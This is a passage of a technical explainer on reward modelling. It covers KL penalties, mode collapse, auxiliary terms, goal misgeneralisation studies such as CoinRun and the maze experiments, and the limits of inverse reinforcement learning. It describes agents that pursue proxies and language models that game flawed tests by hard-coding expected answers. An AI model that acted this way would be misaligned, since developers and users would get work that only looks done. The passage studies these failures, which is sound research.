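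J = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the relation behind DPO, r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

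The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π* to π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β log Z doesn't depend on the policy. So π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that variational inference, a standard way to approximate a probability distribution, uses the same mathematical argument.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. At the optimum, the odds of the better answer are e^(1/β) times its odds under the reference model.

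| Weight β | Probability of the better answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 23.2% |

At β = 1, even a perfectly trained policy gives the worse answer more than three quarters of the time. The penalty does a lot of harm if the reward is right, but it limits the damage if the reward model ranks the two answers the wrong way round.

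The useful size of β depends on the scale of the reward. If two good answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second. At β = 0.01, it produces the first about 22,000 times as often, so a small difference in reward, which could easily be an error in the reward model, all but eliminates the second answer.

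### Reading the optimum as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by a likelihood (how well that possibility explains the evidence), and rescales the results to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for π* has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

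The comparison is exact with a suitable reward. Suppose an expert would accept one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of acceptance. The reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. At β = 1, the optimum gives the better answer a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. The company would get the same mixture without any training by having the reference model write answers and discarding those the expert rejected. Halving β is equivalent to requiring two independent experts to accept an answer, and raises the better answer's share to 50%. With four experts, or β = 0.25, its share is 90%.

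Korbak and colleagues use this to separate two ways training can go wrong. A poor reward or reference model can make π* the wrong target, or training can fail to reach a good π*.

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning pushes the model towards a few high-scoring texts. A method that matches a target distribution, but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to the penalised version. That comparison is better evidence for their claim than the equivalence is, because two exact descriptions of one objective have the same optimum. They acknowledge that their view doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training, and offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

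The formula may matter less in practice because training often stops well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often differ little in effect from stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance from the reference. It cites a finding that, at the same distance, training with the penalty gained more surrogate reward but no more true reward.

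### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a language model gives. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this narrowing lowers Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, as training goes on. A model can therefore become less likely to solve a problem within a hundred attempts even as it becomes more likely to solve it on the first.

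The optimum alone doesn't explain this when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under a KL penalty, all the right answers have the same reward, so they keep the proportions they had relative to one another in the reference model. Without a penalty, every mixture of right answers earns the maximum reward.

The learning process, however, can favour one right answer over another. Suppose a model gives one right answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Ordinary gradient ascent raises a right answer's score at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more common right answer gains faster. With very small steps, the ratio between the two right answers grows from 3:1 to 24:1 by the time the wrong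 answer is down to 1%, and to about 74:1 by the time it is down to 0.1%. With a KL penalty of any weight, the optimum would have a ratio of 3:1. Real models share parameters between answers, so their figures will differ, but the example shows that diversity can disappear even when no term in the objective penalises it.

Recent papers disagree about the main cause of mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes it to variance that accumulates over long training runs and degrades the target distribution.

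*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence in the derivation above is an average over the policy's own answers, so it penalises the policy heavily for giving answers that π* rarely gives, but only lightly for leaving out good answers. An average over the answers of π* would penalise those omissions more. Both versions are zero only when the policy equals π*, so the direction can't change the optimum if the policy can represent π*. The explanation therefore requires limited capacity or incomplete training.

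*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The paper argues that this trade-off is worthwhile when the original model is already capable, but that the penalty can hold back learning when that model is weak.

The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the penalty prevents collapse shows only that every answer with a non-zero probability under the reference model keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum. In the two-answer example with β = 0.01, the probability of the worse answer is about 3 in 10^43, so it would never appear in practice. Other remedies work on the training data. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes one that deliberately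 keeps good but rare answers and another that rewards novelty as well as usefulness.

### Fading a weight to zero

If an added term helps early in training but moves the optimum later, one compromise is to reduce its weight to zero during training. The final objective is then the main loss alone, with its original optimum. Whether the trained system reaches that optimum depends on the shape of the main loss.

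In the earlier example with a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ², the weighted sum has its minimum at θ = 10/(1 + λ). As λ falls to zero, the minimum moves smoothly to 10 and gradient descent follows it, so the auxiliary loss has no effect on the final value of θ.

Now take a main loss with two valleys:

L_main = (θ² − 1)² + 0.2θ

The main loss has two minima, a better one near θ = −1, where the loss is about −0.20, and a worse one near θ = 1, where it is about 0.20. Adding an auxiliary loss of (θ − 1)² with a weight of 2 removes the better minimum and leaves a single one at θ = 0.98. If the weight then fades slowly to zero, the better minimum reappears, but a region of higher loss separates it from θ, which settles at 0.97. Gradient descent on the main loss alone, starting from −0.5, would have reached the better minimum.

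A temporary auxiliary loss can have a lasting effect on a model even when the main loss ends up as low as possible. Suppose a model predicts a·x_1 + b·x_2, and in all the training data x_1 = x_2 = 1 and the correct output is 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent on the main loss alone gives a = b = 0.5. Adding an auxiliary loss of (a − 1)² can lead to a = 1 and b = 0 instead, and the model stays there when the auxiliary weight reaches zero because the main loss has no gradient at that point. Both models fit the training data, but on a new input with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1. Such effects also matter to whether an added term can become a goal of the system.

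In reinforcement learning, the added term also affects what the agent experiences. If the curious agent spends its early training in front of the static, it may never reach the goal. Removing the bonus makes reaching the goal optimal again, but the agent has no experience from which to learn this.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method called PIES that gradually shrinks a shaping reward so that, by the end of training, it no longer affects which policies are optimal. This guarantee applies only to the objective, and a deep network can still converge to a poor local optimum. The same paper describes potentials that change over time and still preserve the optimal policy. They do so because each step adds the next state's potential, evaluated at the next time step, and the following step subtracts it. If a developer instead multiplies an ordinary shaping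 reward by a weight that shrinks during an episode, the terms no longer cancel exactly. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) considers it unresolved how the speed of such changes affects the stability of learning.

### Terms that nobody wrote

Even a developer who adds nothing to the loss doesn't get a procedure that simply follows it downhill. Gradient descent moves in straight steps of some size h, while the steepest path is usually curved. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2020 that the steps stay closer to the steepest path of a slightly different loss:

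L̃ = L + (h/4) ‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient. Researchers call an effect of this kind implicit regularisation, because the procedure supplies a term that no one put in the objective.

The derivation compares one step with a short piece of a smooth path. Following the steepest path of a loss L̃ for a time h takes the parameters from θ to approximately

θ − h∇L̃ + (h²/2) ∇²L̃ ∇L̃

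where ∇²L̃ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes along the way. A gradient step ends at θ − h∇L. Write L̃ = L + hL_1 and ignore terms smaller than h². The two end points match if

∇L_1 = ½ ∇²L ∇L

The right-hand side is the gradient of ¼‖∇L‖², which gives the extra term.

For L = θ²/2 and h = 0.1, one gradient step multiplies θ by 0.9. Following the path of steepest descent for the same time would multiply θ by 0.9048 on L and by 0.9003 on L̃. The approximation using L̃ gets worse as the steps get larger, and it leaves out the noise from training on small batches.

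Any setting that minimises L also minimises the extra term, because a squared length is never negative and the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at any minimum. Finite steps therefore do not move the optimum, but they can change which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

For example, suppose a model with two parameters predicts the product ab, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. From a = 2 and b = 0, the path of steepest descent ends at about (2.06, 0.49). Gradient descent with step size h = 0.3 ends at about (1.97, 0.51), where the loss surface is slightly flatter. The extra term causes this difference. It depends on a² + b² as well as on the error, so it pulls the path towards smaller, more balanced parameters.

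An auxiliary loss also changes the unwritten term. If L = L_main + λL_aux, squaring the gradient of the sum produces

(hλ/2) ∇L_main · ∇L_aux

in addition to a separate term for each loss. This product is negative where the two gradients conflict and positive where they agree, so it slightly favours regions of conflict. With h = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, its coefficient is only 0.0005, but it depends on both losses together, and a developer who examined either one alone would not find it.

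## Whether an added term becomes a goal of the system

An added term can leave the optimum where it was and still change what a system does in situations that never came up in training. The more serious possibility is that the system comes to pursue the added quantity for its own sake. The case for this has four steps:

1. Training favours whatever scores well on the whole training objective.
2. An auxiliary signal is often denser than the main one and easier to learn.
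3. What a system learns early in training persists.
4. So the system may pursue the auxiliary quantity in situations where it parts from the target.

### What the training objective pays for

The claim that training favours high scores is almost true by definition, but what follows from it depends on whether the added term is a reward or a loss. An auxiliary reward makes the behaviour that earns it more common, whereas an auxiliary loss, such as UNREAL's pixel control, affects the acting policy only through shared features. The four-step argument is therefore much stronger for auxiliary rewards.

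A system trained with an auxiliary reward can come to pursue the bonus in two different ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misspecification, which is a failure of outer alignment, from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. The curious agent in front of the static is a case of misspecification, because watching the static was its optimal policy. The four-step argument adds something new only when pursuing the target would still score better on the objective and the system pursues the auxiliary quantity anyway.

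An added term can become a goal of the system when training rarely or never distinguishes it from the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. It then applies this result to surrogates. If the training objective is a fallible evaluator's verdict, the agent may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. The company's reward model is an evaluator of this kind. These results show that misgeneralisation is possible, but they don't establish how often it happens.

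### CoinRun and the easier goal

Designers often add a term because it is dense. If an agent reaches its goal in one episode in 100, and each episode has 100 steps, it receives the main reward once in 10,000 steps, whereas it receives a curiosity bonus at every step.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected agents to learn proxies that are denser than the intended goal or rely on simpler features. They demonstrated an agent learning a proxy in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

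A success rate can make an agent seem to have partly learned a goal when it has not. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the result by placing the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

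CoinRun had no auxiliary term and no reward for moving right. The experiment shows that an agent can learn an easier proxy from a regularity in its environment. Another of the 2021 experiments involved something closer to an auxiliary quantity. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

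A system may not learn a single proxy. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor in the CoinRun network, which chose actions, had learned a different proxy from the critic, which estimated future reward.

Unlike density, ease of learning is hard to measure in advance. One agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one arbitrary colour channel, and that changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference.

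### The maze study of 2026

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that early learning persists. Brown and Young trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes that each contained one of 12 objects, such as a red cross, made by combining three colours and four shapes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

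Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

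Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between two objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ( score(A) − score(B) )

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 from further training runs in which a second, worthless object could appear.

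Three patterns stood out among the 108 agents:

- Preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds.
- A feature that appeared in both goals became more valued, and it held back the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.
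- Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature. When they shared none, there was no strong effect of order.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the gem experiment. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. An object with features φ has the value

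v = φ · Sw

and the predicted probability that the agent reaches it, when it is the only object, is σ(v). S is a fixed matrix that describes how quickly agents learn each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. For each stage of training, the method adjusts w to increase

p + τ h(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the current goal and h(p) is its entropy, which discourages complete certainty. The adjustments stop when v = 1/τ. If each stage runs to that point, it makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal this value.

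A simplified version reproduces all three patterns. In it, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, every feature starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's value is 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
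| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only 1 more, and red and cross share that increase equally. Nothing in the second stage lowers the value of diamonds.

The full model has 57 fitted numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions by how often each correctly predicted the preferred object:

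| Model | Accuracy, raw rates | Accuracy, leaving out mazes where the agent reached neither |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| No confusion between features | 84.16% | 75.26% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.28% | 71.69% |

(Leaving out those mazes can't change which object an agent prefers. The lower figures in the last column probably arise because rescaling turns some near-ties between rarely chosen objects into apparent preferences, which then count towards the score.)

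Ignoring the first stage lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, while ignoring the order lowers it by only 0.6. The study clearly supports the claim that early learning persists, but gives little support to the stronger claim that it generally outweighs later learning.

The second stage also did not penalise old preferences. The new goal was the only object in these mazes, so an agent could still prefer blue diamonds without losing reward. An old preference that reduced the agent's reward might fade. The study also used one type of network, one algorithm and one seed per training sequence, although the many similar sequences partly make up for having only one seed each.

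Most importantly, these agents trained on goals in sequence, not on a weighted sum, so any conclusion about auxiliary terms is an inference from a different kind of training. The closest match is a bonus whose weight fades to zero, since the agent first learns from one reward and then from another. A bonus that keeps its weight throughout matches less closely, because the main reward is present from the start.

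### From a learned preference to a goal

Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that the system has the auxiliary quantity as a goal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of systems trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. When a robot puts rubbish in a bin and receives a reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The update doesn't insert a representation of the reward or a desire for it, so the robot may become very good at earning reward without ever considering it.

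Turner also argues that agents selected for getting reward need not be motivated by it. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching something red in the mazes with red doors. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but they mostly want food, company and sex.

This is a good objection to the idea that a curiosity bonus produces an agent that wants bonuses. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion in step 4, which concerns the quantity that the bonus measures. Turner expects agents to come to value things that regularly accompanied reward, such as tidy rooms, and a novelty bonus accompanies unfamiliar places. An agent that seeks out unfamiliar places but is indifferent to the bonus would fit Turner's account and the four-step argument equally well. So would an agent that has no goal, only a habit of turning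 into corridors it hasn't seen. All of these agents are a problem for someone who wants the agent to reach the exit.

The objection also doesn't cover every kind of system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts their results and scores them with a learned reward model. If the training reward is R + λb, the reward model learns to predict R + λb and the agent searches for plans that score well on that prediction, so the added term is literally part of what the agent optimises. A better model of the world would also make the agent better at earning the bonus b. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far networks without such explicit planning do something similar internally.

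Language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen any reasoning they already produce about how to score well. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Some critics say that language models already optimise reward, citing their tendency to exploit flawed tests. Turner replies that when a model writes the expected answers into its code, it has found an unintended way to do the task, but this doesn't show that it values the score.

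Part of this dispute comes from the word "goal". The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which a trained system acts to bring about, from success metrics, such as reward during training. After developers release a system, it continues to pursue its target states, but an added reward would go on shaping its behaviour only if the system keeps learning.

For systems that do search for ways to achieve an internal objective, Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how that objective could be a proxy. They call the result proxy alignment, and illustrate it with two cleaning robots:

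- One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. Later, it scatters the dust again so that it can keep sweeping.
- The other maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor. Later, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might produce proxies like these, including that a proxy can be simpler to represent and saves the system from working out at every step what serves the real objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than feeling pain. A designer who adds a well-chosen bonus does some of this reasoning for the system in advance, as with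 the thirst penalty for the agent that needed food.

If the system runs an internal search, pressure to save computation favours proxies, and so could give an auxiliary quantity a place in the system's internal objective. But the same pressure makes the system less likely to run a search, because habits need even less computation, so the system may end up with no internal objective.

### Training where the goals come apart

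If the problem is that training cases rarely separate the target from a proxy, the obvious remedy is to train more on ones that do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find such cases without knowing what the proxy is.

They first show why ordinary training can fail. Suppose the best possible return on any level lies between 0 and 1, and the target and the proxy favour different behaviour on a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within α of the best. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this agent.

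Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent achieves. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret when the cheese is somewhere unusual, so the adversary gives it more of these mazes. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels, provided it can observe the whole level.

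They tested this in three small grid worlds: a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, a maze where it was usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels separated the goals, or about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method worked in all three worlds whenever any training levels separated the goals, even if only 1 in 100,000 did.

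That method used a separate program, which developers usually lack, to solve each level and calculate the best possible return. When the same adversary had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training with the keys and chests. High returns were hard to reach by luck there, so the adversary underestimated regret on the levels that mattered. When no training level separated the goals, the adversary could help only if it could create levels that did.

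The guarantee applies to whatever reward defines the regret. If developers calculate regret from R + λb, the method will produce an agent that reliably pursues R + λb, including the static that b rewards. To avoid this, they would have to calculate regret from the main reward alone. That reward would also have to be accurate on rare and unusual levels, where a surrogate is least likely to be accurate.

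### Varying only the weight

In these experiments, researchers changed the levels or the goals but not λ, the weight on an added reward. A direct test of the four-step argument would vary only λ.

The dish maze could be adapted to test this. The agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese and λ for reaching the dish, and the episode ends when it reaches either object. Half of the training levels have a dish but no cheese, which makes the bonus more common than the main reward. In another 49% the cheese is on the dish, and in the remaining 1% they are apart. Each agent trains for the same number of steps, with λ set to a value such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The test uses new levels where the cheese and the dish are apart and equally far from the agent.

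All of these weights are below 1, so the full objective rewards the cheese more than the dish in every test level, and an agent that goes to the dish is not maximising that objective. Some agents might go to the dish even at λ = 0, because the two objects usually appeared together. If the argument is right, the proportion that do so should rise with λ. A flat proportion would count against it.

A rise could mean that a larger bonus strengthens the preference for the dish, or only that it weakens the penalty for choosing it. An agent that always heads for the dish loses 1 − λ on the 1% of training levels where the objects are apart, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 when λ = 0 but by only 0.001 when λ = 0.9. To separate these explanations, another set of agents could train with the bonus for the first half of the run and without it for the second, when the full penalty applies. If they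 still chose the dish more often than agents that had never received the bonus, the early preference would have survived training that penalised it. The 2026 maze study didn't test whether this happens.

A third set could receive the same signal as an auxiliary loss. As in UNREAL, a separate policy would learn from this signal and share its features with the acting policy, but here it would learn to reach the dish. This would test whether the preference can spread through the shared features when the acting policy earns no bonus.

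The experiment would need many seeds, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. If 30% of agents trained without the bonus preferred the dish, and 50% of those trained with it did, detecting the difference reliably would take about 90 agents for each weight. Training that many is feasible in mazes this small.

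## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the objective

The proposed dish experiment tests the effect of a known bonus on behaviour. An auditor usually has to do the reverse and infer a finished system's objective from its behaviour. This is harder because many objectives lead to the same behaviour.

The usual method for inferring an objective from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an observed policy. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000 and recognised that the answer is ambiguous. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. The first algorithms chose the reward under which the observed policy outperformed other policies by the widest margin,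 as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This rule selects a single reward, but that reward may not be the true one.

An analyst also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest is that the system always acts optimally. Two common alternatives allow for randomness. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, and an entropy-maximising agent maximises reward plus α times the entropy of its choices. For a single choice, both models give

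π(a) ∝ exp( r(a)/α )

If α = 1 and the agent picks A over B 73% of the time, the analyst infers that A's reward is higher by 1.

### What unlimited data leaves open

A reward is partially identifiable if even unlimited data can't narrow it down to one function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. They assumed the analyst has the right behavioural model.

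| Change to the reward | Example | Data that can't detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Add 3 for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step back (no discounting) | Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising policies |
| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action | A coin toss gives 1 either way, or 2 for heads and 0 for tails | The same three kinds of policy |
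| Rescaling | Double every reward | Optimal policies |
| Reordering the worse options | Three options give 3, 2 and 1, or 3, 1 and 2 | Optimal policies |
| Changing rewards in places the agent can't reach | A sealed room contains 1 point or 1,000 | Records of anything the agent does |

The company's assistant makes a single choice for each question, which is the answer it gives. Adding 100 to the reward for every possible answer to a question does not change its behaviour, because this is a case of potential-based shaping. We can therefore learn from the logs which answers the assistant favours, but not whether it earns more reward on chemistry questions than on history ones.

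Ratings can be more informative than behaviour, and raters' mistakes can even help. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. If mistakes follow the formula above with α = 1, A is ahead of B by 1 and ahead of C by 2. A rater who never made mistakes would always choose A, which would reveal only that A is better than B and C. But Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends heavily on exactly how the mistakes are distributed.

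### The same behaviour in a new environment

These ambiguities are mostly harmless if the analyst uses the fitted reward only in the environment it came from. Skalse and Abate show that, for Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising agents, all the remaining candidate rewards rank every policy in the same order in that environment. The candidates may rank policies differently in a new environment.

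Consider an agent that can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability. One possible reward function gives 1 for either room, while another gives 101 for red and −99 for blue. The gamble is worth 1 on average under both, so the agent takes the 5 in either case and its choice does not distinguish them. If the probability of the red room rises to 60%, the gamble is still worth 1 under the first function but is worth 21 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change at all, its expected reward under the fitted function could take any value in the new environment. This result requires that the reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does here.

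Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for 1.5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so it waits. It would also wait if waiting gave −9 immediately and 11.5 one step later, because −9 + 0.9 × 11.5 is also 1.35. With a discount factor of 0.8, waiting is worth 1.2 under the first reward function and 0.2 under the second, so the agent would wait under the first and take the 1 under the second.

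### Why a sum hides its parts

If the training reward is r_main + λ r_aux, the policy depends only on the total. At best, then, behaviour reveals the total, with all the ambiguities above. For any function g,

(r_main + λg) + λ(r_aux − g) = r_main + λ r_aux

so an analyst can move any amount from one term to the other without changing the predicted behaviour. Doubling r_aux and halving λ makes no difference either.

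Suppose the assistant earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for naming a source. Even an analyst who recovered the exact total for every answer couldn't tell whether the developers had added a bonus for sources or had trained a single reward model on raters who liked them. The analyst can recover the weight on sources, λ, only if they already know what both terms measure. For example, with an entropy weight of 1, the assistant would choose a correct answer without a source about twice as often as a wrong answer with one. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.7, which equals the difference in reward, 1 − λ, so λ is about 0.3.

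An auxiliary loss such as UNREAL's pixel control isn't part of this total. If the playing policy were optimal for the game, the fitted reward would not reflect pixel control.

### Mistaking the reference for a preference

The KL penalty shows how a hidden term can reverse the analyst's conclusion. Writing out the penalty gives

E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) = E[ r + β log π_ref ] + β × entropy of π

Training with a KL penalty is equivalent to training with an entropy bonus on a different reward, one that also favours answers the reference model gave often.

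Take the earlier question with two answers, where the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better answer 23.2% of the time. An analyst who knows the weight but assumes that training used only an entropy bonus would infer these values, up to a constant:

better answer: 1 + log 0.1 = −1.30

worse answer: 0 + log 0.9 = −0.11

The analyst concludes that the system prefers the worse answer by 1.20, although that answer received less reward in training. This conclusion accurately describes what the policy does, but it is wrong about the reward because it counts a tendency inherited from the reference model as a preference. In this example, the analyst gets the order wrong whenever β is above about 0.46.

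An analyst who has the reference model can correct the mistake by using log(π/π_ref) instead of log π. The difference between the two answers is then exactly 1. If β is unknown, the analyst can recover the reward only up to scale, which still ranks the answers correctly.

### Wrong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour

Leaving out the reference model is one way to get the behavioural model wrong. Skalse and Abate determine which errors of this kind still leave the fitted reward usable. If the analyst assumes perfect optimality, none do. Under the entropy-maximising model, the fitted reward is still guaranteed to rank policies correctly if the analyst has the wrong entropy weight, but not if anything else about the model is wrong, including a missing reference model.

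The Boltzmann-rational model applies to more systems if the analyst only wants to know which policies are optimal. For that purpose, it works for any system that takes every action at least some of the time and takes the best ones most often. In the two-answer example, this condition holds at β = 0.2, where the better answer has a probability of 94.3%, but fails at β = 1.

Errors about the environment or the discount factor can be much worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much someone could lose by optimising one instead of the other. Two rewards can produce identical behaviour at one discount factor and be a distance of 1 apart at another, however close the two factors are. An analyst who confuses the factors can't distinguish such rewards, and any single answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them. These are worst cases.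 A 2021 experimental study they cite also found large errors, but the errors shrank as the behavioural model improved.

The obvious remedy is to learn the behavioural model from the data too. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy, so that π = p(R). Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. Three explanations fit the assistant that always names a source:

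- It earns 1 for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- It loses 1 for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- It has a reward of zero for everything and follows fixed habits.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not reliably identify the true objective. Each of these three explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, and any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain at least that much information. A realistic account of goals and biases is probably longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these results semi-formal because the length of a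 description depends on the language used.

They conclude that an analyst has to add assumptions that no observation of behaviour can supply. Some are easy to accept, for example that a program which keeps winning at chess isn't trying to lose. Auditors of trained networks may also have the weights and the training records, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Predicting behaviour instead

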